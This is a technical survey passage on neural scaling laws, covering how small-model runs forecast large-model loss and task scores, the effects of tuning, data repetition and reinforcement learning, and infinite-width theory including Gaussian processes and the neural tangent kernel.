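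Small models need this much searching because fewer settings work well for them. When Lourie and colleagues picked settings at random, 7.9% came within 0.1 bits per character of the best loss at 4 million parameters, and 28.1% did at 134 million. The chance of finding at least one such setting in four random tries is therefore 28% for the smaller model and 73% for the larger one. With 16 tries, the chances are 73% and more than 99%. Even these settings are not very close to the best, because 0.1 bits per character is nearly 0.3 nats per token for a four-character token, far more than the errors in the Delphi forecast.

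Tuning models of every size with equal effort can make the line fitted to the smaller models' losses too steep, and the forecast for a large model too optimistic. More runs with the same poor tuning don't help, because they repeat the same error.

Other choices mattered less. Lourie and colleagues counted parameters in six ways and got a reasonable law each time. This is consistent with the role of parameter counting in the dispute between the Kaplan and Chinchilla scaling laws, which was about how to split compute rather than about the total loss. But learning-rate decay cut the squared error of the forecasts by 98%, though a rough law was visible even without it.

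A model with 4 million parameters trains in under an hour on one graphics processor, so a university laboratory can run a few hundred trials. But Lourie and colleagues warn that small errors compound when researchers extrapolate the loss from such models. They recommend small experiments mainly for finding out which design is better and whether its advantage grows with size. For example, they used small models to compare two positions for a transformer's normalization layers, which keep its internal numbers in a stable range, and found that placing these layers before each main operation works better as models grow.

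Marin avoids a full search at each size by using rules that adjust the learning rate to the size of the run. Its curve therefore predicts the loss a model will reach under those rules, which may be slightly higher than the best loss that model could reach.

### What a forecast takes for granted

The data mixture is the easiest condition to overlook. Snowball's training text contained more code than the 129-billion-parameter model's did. Code is easier to predict than ordinary prose, so the extra code lowers the loss, as Dial notes. A scaling law fitted to one mixture would mispredict the loss on the other, even with the same architecture. The same problem arises when a developer changes the mixture partway through a run.

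Whether a forecast applies also depends on the balance between parameters and data. Marin designed the Delphi recipe to minimise loss for a given amount of compute, so the curve of loss against compute doesn't apply to a smaller model trained on many more tokens. The formula with separate terms for N and D can still forecast that model's loss, but testing the forecast requires a ladder that includes such runs.

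Loss forecasts also depend on training staying stable. While preparing the 535-billion-parameter run, Dial's team found that one part of the recipe looked fine until they raised a learning rate by 20%. The largest gradient spikes then rose from about 6 times the median to about 60 times, and at a 40% increase they reached about 700 times. The team also found that the loss eventually diverged without a penalty on very large output values, but only when they trained models on far more tokens than the compute-optimal number. Neither problem would show in a curve fitted to stable runs of ordinary length. To reduce the risk, the team ran many trials on the new hardware before the launch and kept most of the design from its two earlier mixture-of-experts runs, which had finished without a single loss spike.

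Finally, a forecast depends heavily on the largest of the small runs. *Delphi Midtraining Interactive Scaling*, an online chart, lets readers remove runs from a ladder of Delphi models in mid-training, a phase that follows the main pretraining. Without the largest small run, the predictions for runs of 10²¹ and 10²² operations get worse, and as more of the larger runs are removed, the fit breaks down. The last few runs in a ladder cost the most, so leaving them out to save money makes the forecast less reliable.

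### Training on the same data again

Chinchilla's formula treats every training token as new. If a developer trains a model on the same text ten times, the formula counts ten times as much data, although the model learns less from each additional pass, or epoch.

*Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* dealt with this by replacing D with an effective amount of data:

D_eff = U + U r (1 − e^(−(R−1)/r))

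U is the number of unique tokens, R is the number of epochs, and r is a constant fitted to the runs. If r is 15, four epochs are worth 3.7 epochs of fresh text, and forty are worth about 15. At this value of r, repeated text is never worth more than 16 times its length, however long training lasts. The formula makes a similar adjustment for models with more parameters than the data can support.

In this formula another epoch always helps, if only a little. In practice, a model that sees the same text too often begins to memorise it, and its loss on new text rises. Baron, Berman and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Data-Constrained Scaling with Hyperparameter Transfer and Ensembling*, describe a newer formula, by Lovelace and colleagues, that adds a term for this overfitting:

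L = E + A/N^α + B/(UR)^β + P (R − 1)^δ (N/U^γ)^κ

P, δ, γ and κ are also constants to fit, and this γ is unrelated to the one above. The last term is zero for a single epoch, so the formula reduces to Chinchilla's. That term grows with more epochs or a larger model, and shrinks with more unique text.

When Baron and colleagues applied this formula to a dataset of 100 million tokens, they got the odd result that predicted loss was lowest at a compute budget between 10¹⁸ and 10¹⁹ operations and rose with more compute. They attribute much of the problem to hyperparameters. Earlier studies had used the same weight decay for every run, but the best amount differs between runs. Weight decay shrinks the parameters slightly at each step, which makes memorising harder. By their fit, training for eight times as many epochs requires about four times as much weight decay, and a model ten times larger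 requires about 2.5 times as much.

With these adjustments, and with predictions averaged over several separately trained models, the loss fell steadily as compute increased. It reached 3.27 nats at 10¹⁹ operations, compared with 3.35 for the earlier recipe, and fell below 3.20 at 10²⁰. Baron and colleagues checked their rules at up to 12 times the compute of the runs they had fitted. Kim, Kotha and colleagues had found something similar in *Pre-training under Infinite Compute*. With a fixed amount of text and the usual settings, larger models and more epochs led to overfitting. When the team tuned the weight decay, to as much as 30 times the standard value, the loss again followed a power law in the number of parameters.

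The overfitting term in such a formula therefore depends on both the limits of the data and how well the researchers tuned their models. A forecast that more compute will make a model worse may be correct for one training recipe but wrong for a better one. Repeating the data a few times causes less trouble. The larger models in Uslu and colleagues' particle-physics test went through their data about 2.8 times, and the forecasts remained accurate even though none of the runs used for the fit had completed a full pass.

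### Forecasting from the full configuration

Since the result depends on so many settings, some researchers have tried to include them in the forecast. *Unified Neural Scaling Laws* (Caballero, Jaini and colleagues, 2026) uses one large formula, whose inputs can include the number of parameters, dataset size, number of training steps and hyperparameters such as the learning rate. Unlike a plain power law, its curve can turn upwards, which is necessary to represent overfitting or a learning rate that is too high. In the paper's tests, the formula extrapolated considerably more accurately than simpler ones. However, it has many more constants to estimate, and some ladders determine even five constants poorly, so a developer with only a few dozen runs should be cautious about using it.

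Zhang, Wen and Ma (2026), in *Configuration-to-Performance Scaling Law with Neural Ansatz*, predicted loss with a language model rather than a hand-written formula alone. They first fitted Chinchilla's formula to the best run for each combination of model size (N) and number of training tokens (D). They then trained a language model with 1.7 billion parameters to predict how far a run's loss would be from the formula's value, given a description of the run that included its architecture, optimiser, learning rate and batch size. It was trained on 3,225 public runs of models with up to 430 million parameters.

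The predictor was tested on larger models, in runs that used up to ten times more compute than any it had learned from. Its average error was more than 40% lower than the Chinchilla formula's on one collection of runs and more than 20% lower on another. It also ranked runs better, with a rank correlation between predicted and actual losses of 0.93 in the second collection, compared with 0.77 for the formula.

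The comparison somewhat favours the predictor, because Chinchilla's formula gives the same forecast for every run with the same N and D, and Zhang and colleagues had fitted it only to the best runs. It was therefore bound to miss on badly tuned ones. A power law designed to choose the learning rate and batch size did about as well at that task as the predictor. The predictor is most useful to a developer who cannot use the ideal settings, for instance because a large cluster needs large batches to run efficiently, and who wants to know how much this will raise the loss.

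Zhang and colleagues don't expect the predictor to work for a new architecture or dataset without further training on runs that use it. They also removed unstable and unfinished runs from their data, so the predictor cannot identify configurations that are likely to fail.

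## Does a forecast of loss tell us what a model will be able to do?

Even a loss forecast accurate to 1% does not determine which questions a model will answer correctly. Researchers predict task scores from compute in two main ways. In the two-step method, they predict the loss from compute and then convert the loss into a score. In the direct method, they fit a curve from compute to the score. Both methods can work well for tasks that small models can already partly do, and for averages over many such tasks, but they do not work well when every small model scores close to zero.

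### From compute to loss to score

The first step is an ordinary scaling law, but researchers often fit it to the loss on a benchmark's correct answers instead of the loss on general text, since a model can get better at general text without getting much better at arithmetic. For the second step, *Item Response Scaling Laws* (2026) gives the usual formula:

score ≈ a · σ(b(L − l₀)) + c, where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z))

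The function σ is a sigmoid, an S-shaped curve that rises from 0 to 1. Here c is the score of a model that guesses, a is the gap between that score and the best achievable one, l₀ is the loss at which the score is halfway between the two, and b, which is negative, sets how steeply the score rises as loss falls. On a four-way multiple-choice test with c = 0.25, a = 0.7, l₀ = 0.8 and b = −8, a fall in loss from 1.2 to 1.0 raises the score from 28% to 37%. A further fall to 0.8 raises it to 60%.

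Fitting the sigmoid requires models on both sides of its bend. Marin's smaller Delphi models were too weak for this, so Marin fitted the second step, which predicts accuracy from loss, to other developers' models. This works only if loss and accuracy are related in the same way for Delphi as for those models.

With suitable models, the two steps can be accurate. *How Model Growth, Recursion, and Boundary Operators Influence Scaling Exponents* (2026) applies them separately to 17 tasks and combines the results into one benchmark score. For a run of about 1.2 × 10²¹ operations, the method gave 0.3837, and the measured score was 0.3865.

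Performance on single tasks is harder to forecast. In *Language Models Scale Reliably with Over-Training and on Downstream Tasks*, Gadre, Smyrnis and colleagues (2025) trained 104 models with up to 6.9 billion parameters and related the models' error rates to their loss on general web text. They predicted the error rates of the largest models from runs that used a twentieth of the compute. The table shows the gap between the predicted and measured error rates, as a percentage of the measured rate, for three models that differ only in their training data.

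| Training data | Average of 17 tasks | LAMBADA (last word of a passage) | HellaSwag (likeliest continuation) |
|---|---|---|---|
| C4 | 0.14% | 15% | 80% |
| RedPajama | 0.05% | 14% | 26% |
| RefinedWeb | 2.9% | 17% | 82% |

Averaging helps because errors on different tasks partly cancel. But Gadre and colleagues had picked the 17 tasks because at least one small model already scored 10 points above chance on them. The best results were also partly luck. When the team left one 1.4-billion-parameter model out of the fit, the prediction error for RedPajama rose from 0.05% to 10.6%.

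### How often a task follows the trend

The 17 tasks came from a larger set of 46. Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, re-examined all 46 and found that only 18, or 39%, improve along a straight line once the loss is suitably transformed. On the other 28, as the loss fell, scores got worse, rose and then dropped, jumped around, showed no trend, or stayed flat and then rose sharply.

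Small changes in set-up also changed the relationship between loss and test scores. On CoQA, a test of questions about a passage, models trained on RedPajama seemed to improve sooner than models trained on C4 when loss was measured on C4 text, but the order reversed when loss was measured on computer code. CommonsenseQA scores rose and fell in Gadre and colleagues' models but followed a clean curve in a second team's, which differed in architecture, question format and the number of answer choices. BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, showed no visible trend in the second team's models because their losses were too close together.

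Lourie, Hu and Cho drew on only two collections of models, and they present their result as an assessment of current practice, so the 39% could differ for other models or under future practice. Still, a developer who assumes that a given task will follow the usual curve is taking a considerable risk.

### Sudden abilities and the scoring rule

The longest argument has been about tasks on which scores stay flat and then rise sharply as models grow. In 2022, Wei and colleagues called such abilities "emergent" because small models lack them, larger models have them, and the small models' scores show no sign of the change. If that is right, a curve fitted to those scores can't predict when the ability will appear.

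Schaeffer and colleagues replied in 2023 that the scoring rule produces many of these jumps. Their example, which Gadre and colleagues restate, is a task that counts an answer as correct only if every token is right. If the answer has ℓ tokens and the model gives each correct token a probability p, the chance of a fully correct answer is p^ℓ. Since the loss per token is −log p, this is the same as

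score = e^(−ℓ × loss)

In the table below, the loss on the correct answer halves with every tenfold increase in compute, which is a perfectly smooth power law.

| Compute | Loss per token | Probability per token | 10-token answer correct | 50-token answer correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.4 | 67% | 1.8% | 0.0% |
| 10 | 0.2 | 82% | 13.5% | 0.0% |
| 100 | 0.1 | 90% | 36.8% | 0.7% |
| 1,000 | 0.05 | 95% | 60.7% | 8.2% |
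| 10,000 | 0.025 | 98% | 77.9% | 28.7% |
| 100,000 | 0.0125 | 99% | 88.2% | 53.5% |

On a 200-question test with 50-token answers, the first two models would almost certainly score zero, the third would get one or two questions right, and the last would get more than half. The probability per token rises steadily from the first model to the last, so the jump in scores does not reflect a sudden change inside the models.

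This explains the jump, but the jump still matters to anyone who needs the whole answer to be correct, such as a programmer whose code fails if one token is wrong. The same effect makes the forecast sensitive to small errors. If the predicted loss on a 50-token answer is off by 0.02 nats per token, about 1% of Chinchilla's total loss, the predicted chance of getting the whole answer right is off by a factor of 2.7.

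The scoring rule does not explain every jump either. Lourie, Hu and Cho cite later work in which some jumps remained after researchers changed the metric. A third explanation is that too few models were tested. With five models spread over many orders of magnitude of compute, a steep but smooth curve looks like a step.

### Fitting the score directly

Taking logarithms in the formula above gives −log(score) = ℓ × loss. If the loss on the answers falls toward zero as a power of compute, then −log(score) does too. Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*, arrived at this form by experiment, without deriving it:

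−log Q = A/C^α

Q is the score, C is compute, and A and α are constants for each benchmark. For multiple-choice tests, the team first rescales the score so that guessing counts as 0 and answering everything correctly counts as 1. The curve is S-shaped, like the 10-token column of the table, and needs only two constants. It has no counterpart to the irreducible loss, E, because the team assumes that a model with unlimited compute would answer everything correctly. That assumption fails for benchmarks with wrongly marked answers, so the team offers a version with a lower ceiling for them.

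Krajewski and colleagues trained models with up to 17 billion parameters at 20 tokens per parameter. They fitted the direct law, which predicts benchmark scores without first predicting loss, to runs of up to 6 × 10²¹ operations and used it to predict runs with up to 6.7 times as much compute. The average error over 12 benchmarks was 2.0 percentage points, and the largest was 5.6 points, on the school arithmetic test GSM8K. In a separate comparison, the direct law had an average error of 1.5 points, while two versions of the two-step method missed by 4.4 and 4.7 points. Krajewski and colleagues attribute the two-step method's larger errors to mistakes in the predicted loss that carry over into the second step. A more flexible direct curve fitted the small runs better than the simple law but predicted the large ones slightly worse.

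OpenAI had made a similar forecast for GPT-4. According to Krajewski and colleagues, the company extrapolated the average logarithm of the HumanEval pass rate from its small models.

Several differences between the two studies favour the direct law and may explain why these results seem to conflict with the 39%. Krajewski and colleagues chose 12 popular benchmarks, whereas the 46 tasks include many from BIG-bench, a large collection of unusual tests. They also kept the ratio of tokens to parameters fixed for their main law and trained on a mixture that included code and mathematics. When they switched to C4, a dataset of ordinary web text, the models stayed at chance on code and mathematics, and scores on 8 of the 12 benchmarks were far enough above chance to fit.

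Two other differences probably matter more. Krajewski and colleagues dropped every run that scored less than 5 points above chance, which removes the flat part of the curve where forecasts fail. Their largest runs also used about 4 × 10²² operations, roughly five times as many as the largest run in Gadre and colleagues' collection, so some tasks that looked trendless in that collection may have been tasks that no model in it could yet do. Finally, Lourie, Hu and Cho counted a sudden S-shaped rise as irregular, while the direct law can fit one.

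Together, the studies suggest that scores become predictable once models are clearly above chance, and that the compute needed to reach that point varies by task. Krajewski and colleagues say much the same about their own law. This is little help to a developer who wants to know when an ability will first appear. The direct law would also fail, at any model size, on tasks whose scores fall with scale.

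### Giving small models a hint

A curve fitted to the scores of smaller models can badly underestimate a larger model's score. *Hinted Scaling Laws* (van Adrichem, Bailey and colleagues, 2026) fitted a standard sigmoid to the GSM8K scores of Delphi models trained with up to 10²⁰ operations. The largest Delphi model scored 25.9%, 13 points above the forecast. Adding models trained with up to 10²² operations reduced the error only to 12 points.

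Their remedy is to make the test easier by degrees. They show a model part of a worked solution, or let a stronger "teacher" model influence each token it writes, and they vary the amount of help, H. Even weak models then get some questions right, and more help raises the score in much the same way as more compute. The team fits one surface to all the results:

score = max(F, B + (A − B) · σ(β₁ log C + β₂H + β₃))

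F is the floor for weak models, and A and B are the upper and lower ends of the sigmoid. Comparing the two slopes, β₁ and β₂, shows how much compute has the same effect as a given amount of help. Setting H to zero gives the forecast for the original test.

When the teacher had the solutions in front of it, the surface fitted to models of up to 10²⁰ operations predicted the largest model's score to within 3 points, even though that model used a thousand times as much compute. This was a back-test, since Marin had already trained the largest model. Across several families of models and three benchmarks, hints cut the median error from 21 points to 4.3. Hints don't remove the noise, though. The team trained extra copies of the small Delphi models from different random starting values, and without those copies the average error for Delphi rose from 3.3 to 10.2 points.

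The method needs correct worked solutions, and its best results also needed a teacher model that could already do the task. Both are available for school arithmetic, but for an ability that no existing model has, a forecaster would have to rely on human solutions, which small models may be too weak to use. Delphi models below 10²² operations scored at most 12% on GSM8K even when the researchers showed them the whole solution.

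### Learning from other people's models

Instead of training a ladder of models of increasing size, which is expensive, researchers can test hundreds of existing models. But the developers of those models used different training recipes, so compute alone does not explain their scores well. *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* (Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto, 2024) therefore uses scores on standard benchmarks in place of compute.

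"Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance" analyzes eight benchmark scores for each of 77 models. Three underlying quantities account for about 97% of the variation in these scores, and the first, a kind of general ability, accounts for nearly 80%. Within a family of models trained in the same way, general ability rises linearly with the logarithm of compute, at a rate that differs between families. A sigmoid then converts the three quantities into a predicted score on a new task.

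Ruan and colleagues tried this on four tasks that Wei and colleagues had labelled emergent, fitting the curve to weaker models and predicting the performance of stronger ones. With so many models, the reported jumps appeared as smooth, steep curves. For two-digit multiplication, the typical error was about 10 points, compared with about 35 for a curve based on compute. The team also published its formulas in May 2024 and tested them four months later on 20 newer models, including one with 405 billion parameters. The predictions held up well. This is good evidence that at least some "emergent" abilities were predictable, though most of the fits included models that had already begun to improve.

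This approach is harder to apply to a model that hasn't been trained yet, because it predicts the model's score on a hard task from its scores on easier benchmarks. A forecaster can estimate those benchmark scores from compute and earlier models of the same family, but must then assume again that the training recipe will stay the same. Ruan and colleagues recommend the method mainly for studying what can be done with a model after pretraining.

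Recipes change, sometimes quickly. In *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026) asked what score developers can reach with a given pretraining budget after post-training, the further training that follows pretraining. They used thousands of public models to estimate the score that 98% of models fall below at each amount of compute. They then checked whether the estimates from one period still held for models released in the next.

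The line still fit newer models on four of six benchmarks, where the share scoring below it stayed within two percentage points of 98%. In mathematics the line kept moving up. For models with 13 billion parameters, the attainable score on the hardest level of a set of competition problems rose from 3% at the start of the data to 94% at the end. On MMLU-Pro, a harder version of the MMLU exam, it rose from 15% to 52%. These comparisons fix the number of parameters but not the compute, so longer pretraining may explain part of the rise. Even so, a forecast made from the early models would have been far too low for mathematics.

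Post-training also adds more on some benchmarks than on others. Before post-training, models were already close to the line on MMLU-Pro but far below it in mathematics and instruction following. A forecast based on pretraining alone would therefore miss much of what the post-trained model can do.

### Letting a network learn the curves

If tasks follow many different curves, a forecaster could learn the shapes from examples instead of fitting a formula. In *Neural Neural Scaling Laws*, Hu, Pan and colleagues (2026) trained a small network, NeuNeu, on the score histories of public training runs. NeuNeu predicts a run's later scores from its scores so far and the probabilities that the model being trained gives to 256,000 tokens of text.

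After the first 20% of a run, NeuNeu predicted scores on 66 tasks with an average error of 1.99 points. A standard sigmoid that maps loss to score had an average error of 3.56 points, even though Hu and colleagues gave it the true future loss. NeuNeu also picked the better of two competing models 77% of the time, against about 64% for the sigmoid. Its prediction ranges were nearly calibrated, with those meant to contain 80% of outcomes containing 77.6%.

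Much of the gain seems to come from the early scores. A version of the network given no token probabilities had an error of 2.11 points on MMLU, compared with 2.02 for the full network and 3.57 for the sigmoid. On HellaSwag the probabilities mattered more, cutting the error from 0.92 to 0.51 points. The method's main limit is that it needs those early scores. A developer can use it to decide whether to continue a run, but only after completing the first fifth of it.

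### Curves for reinforcement learning

Much of a modern model's skill at reasoning comes from reinforcement learning after pretraining, and pretraining loss doesn't measure that stage. Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, looked for a scaling law that does. They track the pass rate, the share of a model's attempts at held-out mathematics problems that are correct, and fit

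R(C) = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid/C)^B)

R₀ is the pass rate at the start, A is the ceiling, C_mid is the compute at which the model has made half the total gain, and B sets how sharply the curve rises. C includes only the compute used for reinforcement learning, which the team measured in hours of processor time.

For a model with 8 billion parameters, they fitted the curve to the first 50,000 hours of a run and extended it to 100,000. The later results followed it closely. The same was true for a larger mixture-of-experts model when they extended the curve from 16,000 to 45,000 hours. These extrapolations cover factors of two and about three, compared with 300 for pretraining loss, and they continue a single run instead of predicting a bigger model from smaller ones. A doubling can also be an easy test. If a run started at 30%, had a ceiling of 60%, and had C_mid at 5,000 hours and B at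 1, its pass rate would be 57.3% after 50,000 hours and 58.6% after 100,000, so a forecast of no change would miss by only 1.3 points.

The curves are more useful for choosing a recipe. Some methods that led early had lower ceilings and fell behind later. In one comparison, computing the model's last layer at higher numerical precision raised the estimated ceiling from 0.52 to 0.61. The team ran the same recipe three times and estimated a margin of error of about ±0.02 on a ceiling. A difference of 0.02 between two recipes may be chance, but the 0.09 gain from higher precision is well outside the margin.

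Estimating a ceiling is difficult before the curve starts to flatten, and many runs end before that. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) compares the sigmoid with a simpler law in which the score rises by the same amount each time compute doubles. Both fit the observed part of the runs almost perfectly, so the fit can't be used to decide which would predict better at higher compute. The simpler law must eventually fail, because no pass rate can exceed 100%. Forecasts in mathematics held up to about twice the observed compute, but those in coding and planning were less reliable.

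All of these curves predict success on held-out problems like those used in training. Khatri and colleagues found that scores on other benchmarks generally improved along with the pass rate on the held-out problems. In runs with small batches, however, the benchmark scores stopped improving early while the pass rate continued to rise.

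## What can be calculated when a network is infinitely wide?

Infinite-width theory assumes that every hidden layer has infinitely many neurons. Under this assumption, a theorist can calculate how the untrained network behaves, how its errors shrink during training, and its average error on new data, all without using results from finished training runs. These calculations closely match real networks in small experiments, but they become unreliable when training substantially changes a network's internal features.

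### Sums of many random neurons

A neuron multiplies each of its inputs by a weight, adds up the results, and passes the total through a simple function φ. The most common choice, ReLU, replaces negative numbers with zero. With one hidden layer of n neurons, the network's output for an input x is

f(x) = (1/√n) Σ a_j φ(w_j · x)

where w_j is the list of weights going into neuron j and a_j is the weight coming out of it. Before training, all these weights are random, so the output is a sum of n independent random terms. By the central limit theorem, the distribution of such a sum approaches a Gaussian, or bell curve, as n grows. Positive and negative terms partly cancel, so the sum grows only as √n, and the factor 1/√n keeps its size steady.

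Neal (1994) showed that the outputs for any finite set of inputs become jointly Gaussian in this limit. A random function with this property is called a Gaussian process. Its mean and covariance describe it completely. The mean is the average output for each input, which is zero here, and the covariance measures how closely the outputs for two inputs vary together. Neal's argument did not give a formula for the covariance. Williams (1996) derived formulas for two kinds of neuron in *Computing with Infinite Networks* and observed that an infinite network may be easier to compute with than a finite one.

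Lee, Bahri and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Neural Networks as Gaussian Processes*, extended the result to networks with many layers. The covariance K of one layer determines that of the next:

K_next(x, x′) = σ_b² + σ_w² · E[φ(u) φ(v)]

Here u and v are Gaussian variables with the previous layer's covariance, E is an average over them, and σ_w² and σ_b² set the spread of the random weights and of the constants (biases) that each neuron adds to its total. For ReLU neurons without biases, the average has an exact formula. If the previous layer's outputs for two inputs have correlation cos θ, the next layer's have correlation

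[sin θ + (π − θ) cos θ] / π

Two inputs that start with a correlation of 0 have correlations of 0.32, 0.49 and 0.60 after one, two and three hidden layers. The correlation keeps rising toward 1, so a very deep network of this kind gives almost the same output for every input and has little to learn from. With other neurons and weight spreads, similar inputs can instead become less correlated with each layer. Lee and colleagues found that accuracy was highest near the predicted boundary between these two behaviours and fell toward chance far from it.

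Their derivation makes the layers infinitely wide one after another. In *Gaussian Process Behaviour in Wide Deep Neural Networks*, Matthews, Rowland and colleagues (2018) proved the harder case in which all the hidden layers widen together, possibly at different rates. This is closer to how people enlarge real networks. The proof covers any φ that grows at most linearly, including the usual choices.

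### Predictions without training

A Gaussian process can make predictions without any gradient descent. In effect, the forecaster considers every function that the random network could compute, gives more weight to those that agree with the training data, and averages them. For a Gaussian process, this average has an exact formula:

prediction(x) = k(x)ᵀ (K + σ²I)⁻¹ y

Here, y is the list of training targets, K is the table of covariances between training examples, k(x) is the list of covariances between the new input and each training example, σ² is the assumed noise in the targets, and I is the identity matrix. A second formula gives the uncertainty of each prediction.

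Lee and colleagues compared these predictions with finite networks trained by gradient descent. They used two sets of small images, MNIST (handwritten digits) and CIFAR-10 (photographs in ten classes), and used separate validation data to choose the settings for each method. The table gives test accuracy for ReLU networks.

| Dataset | Training images | Trained finite network | Infinite network |
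|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 1,000 | 92.5% | 92.8% |
| MNIST | 10,000 | 97.7% | 97.7% |
| MNIST | 50,000 | 98.6% | 98.8% |
| CIFAR-10 | 1,000 | 32.3% | 36.1% |
| CIFAR-10 | 10,000 | 45.5% | 47.8% |
| CIFAR-10 | 45,000 | 53.1% | 55.7% |

The finite networks also came closer to the infinite one as they widened, and the predicted uncertainty closely tracked the actual error. But these were fully connected networks, in which every neuron receives input from every neuron in the layer below. They have no built-in information about which pixels are neighbours, and their 56% accuracy on CIFAR-10 is poor compared with that of networks designed for images. The comparison shows that the limit describes fully connected networks well, but it provides little evidence about whether the limit also describes more accurate types of network.

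Matthews and colleagues made a stricter comparison. They trained finite networks by the same Bayesian averaging, using accurate sampling, and found close agreement with the Gaussian process on five of six datasets. The sampling was so slow that they could use only small networks and small datasets.

### Lazy training

Developers train networks by gradient descent, so a forecaster would like to follow that process directly. This is possible if the parameters θ stay close to their starting values θ₀. The network is then nearly linear in its parameters:

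f(x; θ) ≈ f(x; θ₀) + ∇f(x; θ₀) · (θ − θ₀)

Here ∇f is the gradient of the output, not of the loss. It can depend on x in a complicated way, but in this approximation it stays fixed throughout training.

Suppose the loss is half the sum of squared errors over D training examples, and write e_i for the error on example i, the output minus the target. One step of gradient descent with learning rate η changes the parameters by −η Σ e_i ∇f(x_i). Putting this change into the linear formula shows that the output for any input x changes by

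−η Σ K(x, x_i) e_i, where K(x, x′) = ∇f(x) · ∇f(x′)

K is the neural tangent kernel (NTK), introduced in *Neural Tangent Kernel* (Jacot, Gabriel and Hongler, 2018). It measures how much a correction to the output for one input also changes the output for another. If K(x, x′) is zero, training on x′ does not change the output for x.

For the training examples themselves, K is a D × D table. Each step replaces the list of errors e with e − ηKe, and when the steps are small, the errors after t steps are

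e(t) = exp(−ηKt) e(0)

This formula describes the whole of training. Jacot and colleagues proved that it becomes exact as the hidden layers widen, provided the steps are small and the network is trained on squared error. In the infinite-width limit, the kernel stays constant during training and depends only on the network's depth, the function φ and the spread of the starting parameters, not on their particular random values.

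The kernel stays constant because training a wide network requires only tiny changes to each parameter. In the one-layer formula above, each neuron's contribution is multiplied by 1/√n, which is 0.01 when n = 10,000. If every outgoing weight moves by 0.01 in a helpful direction, each neuron changes the output by 0.0001, and together they change it by 1. With a million neurons, a movement of 0.001 is enough. The output can therefore change as much as training requires while the internal features, the patterns the neurons respond to, hardly change. Chizat, Oyallon and Bach later named this behaviour lazy training.

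The earlier layers of the network learn too, not only the last. In Jacot and colleagues' formula for the kernel, one term comes from the last layer and another from all the layers before it. Individual neurons in those earlier layers change less as the network widens, but their combined effect on the output does not vanish.

### Which patterns come first

Each eigenvector of the kernel is a pattern of error that shrinks without changing shape. A pattern with eigenvalue λ shrinks as e^(−ηλt).

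For example, two nearly identical pictures might have different targets, 1 for the first and 0 for the second. If the kernel is 0.505 between each picture and itself and 0.495 between the two, it has two patterns. In one, both outputs are wrong by the same amount in the same direction, and the eigenvalue is 0.505 + 0.495 = 1. In the other, the errors are equal and opposite, and the eigenvalue is 0.505 − 0.495 = 0.01. The table shows what happens if both outputs start at 0 and the learning rate is 0.1.

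| Steps | Shared error remaining | Opposite error remaining | Output for first picture | Output for second picture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 37% | 99% | 0.32 | 0.31 |
| 100 | 0.005% | 90% | 0.55 | 0.45 |
| 1,000 | 0% | 37% | 0.82 | 0.18 |
| 5,000 | 0% | 0.7% | 1.00 | 0.00 |

The network first learns the average of the two targets and only much later learns to tell the pictures apart. A pattern with an eigenvalue 100 times smaller takes 100 times as long to learn. Random mistakes in the labels often fall into patterns with small eigenvalues, so a developer who stops training early can avoid fitting many of them.

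Real data also have widely spread eigenvalues. For 512 MNIST digits, Jacot and colleagues measured the three largest as 0.0457, 0.00108 and 0.00078. The pattern with the largest eigenvalue is almost constant across the images. At the learning rate of 1 they used, the formula implies that the error in this pattern halves in about 15 steps, compared with about 640 and 890 for the next two.

They then trained networks with 100, 1,000 and 10,000 neurons per layer to learn the second pattern. Wider networks followed the predicted path more closely. Narrower ones learned faster than predicted, probably because their kernels grew during training, which has the same effect as a higher learning rate. In a separate test, the kernel grew noticeably over 200 steps in a network of width 500 but stayed almost fixed at width 10,000.

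### Calculating the error on new data

When a lazy network has fitted its training data completely, its average prediction is k(x)ᵀK⁻¹y. This is the Gaussian-process formula without the noise term and with the neural tangent kernel as K. Statisticians call this method kernel regression and had studied it for decades before anyone connected it to neural networks. There is a good approximate formula for its expected test error.

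Bordelon, Canatar and Pehlevan (2020), in *Spectrum Dependent Learning Curves in Kernel Regression and Wide Neural Networks*, derived the formula with methods from statistical physics. Simon, Dickens and colleagues (2021), in *The Eigenlearning Framework*, found an equivalent version that is easier to read. It uses the kernel's patterns over the whole data distribution, not just the training set. Pattern i has eigenvalue λ_i, and v_i is the amount of that pattern in the function that the network should learn. The first step is to find the number κ that satisfies

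D = Σ λ_i / (λ_i + κ) + δ/κ

where D is the number of training examples and δ is an optional penalty on complicated functions, equal to zero for a network that fits its data completely. Each pattern then has a learnability

ℓ_i = λ_i / (λ_i + κ)

which is the fraction of the pattern that the network recovers on average. The expected squared error on new data is

[D / (D − Σ ℓ_i²)] × [Σ (1 − ℓ_i)² v_i² + ε²]

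The second bracket contains the parts of the target that the network has not learned, plus the variance ε² of the noise in the labels. The first bracket is always greater than 1 and accounts for the extra error from fitting chance features of the training set.

With no penalty, the learnabilities add up to exactly D, the number of training examples. Each additional example therefore raises the total by one, and for a given D, one pattern can be more learnable only if others are less so. Simon, Dickens and colleagues proved this exactly, although the error formula relies on an approximation that treats the kernel's patterns as if they were random Gaussian variables.

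Suppose a kernel has 10 patterns with eigenvalue 1 and 1,000 with eigenvalue 0.01. With 100 training examples, κ is 0.1. Each strong pattern has a learnability of 0.91, and together they account for 9 of the 100 units. Each weak pattern has a learnability of 0.09, and together they account for the other 91. For a target with an average squared size of 1, the expected error is 0.01 if the target consists only of strong patterns and 0.99 if it consists only of weak ones, which is almost as bad as always predicting zero. With about 510 examples, the error for the weak patterns falls to 0.51, but the first bracket rises from 1.2 to 2.0, so label noise adds more to the error.

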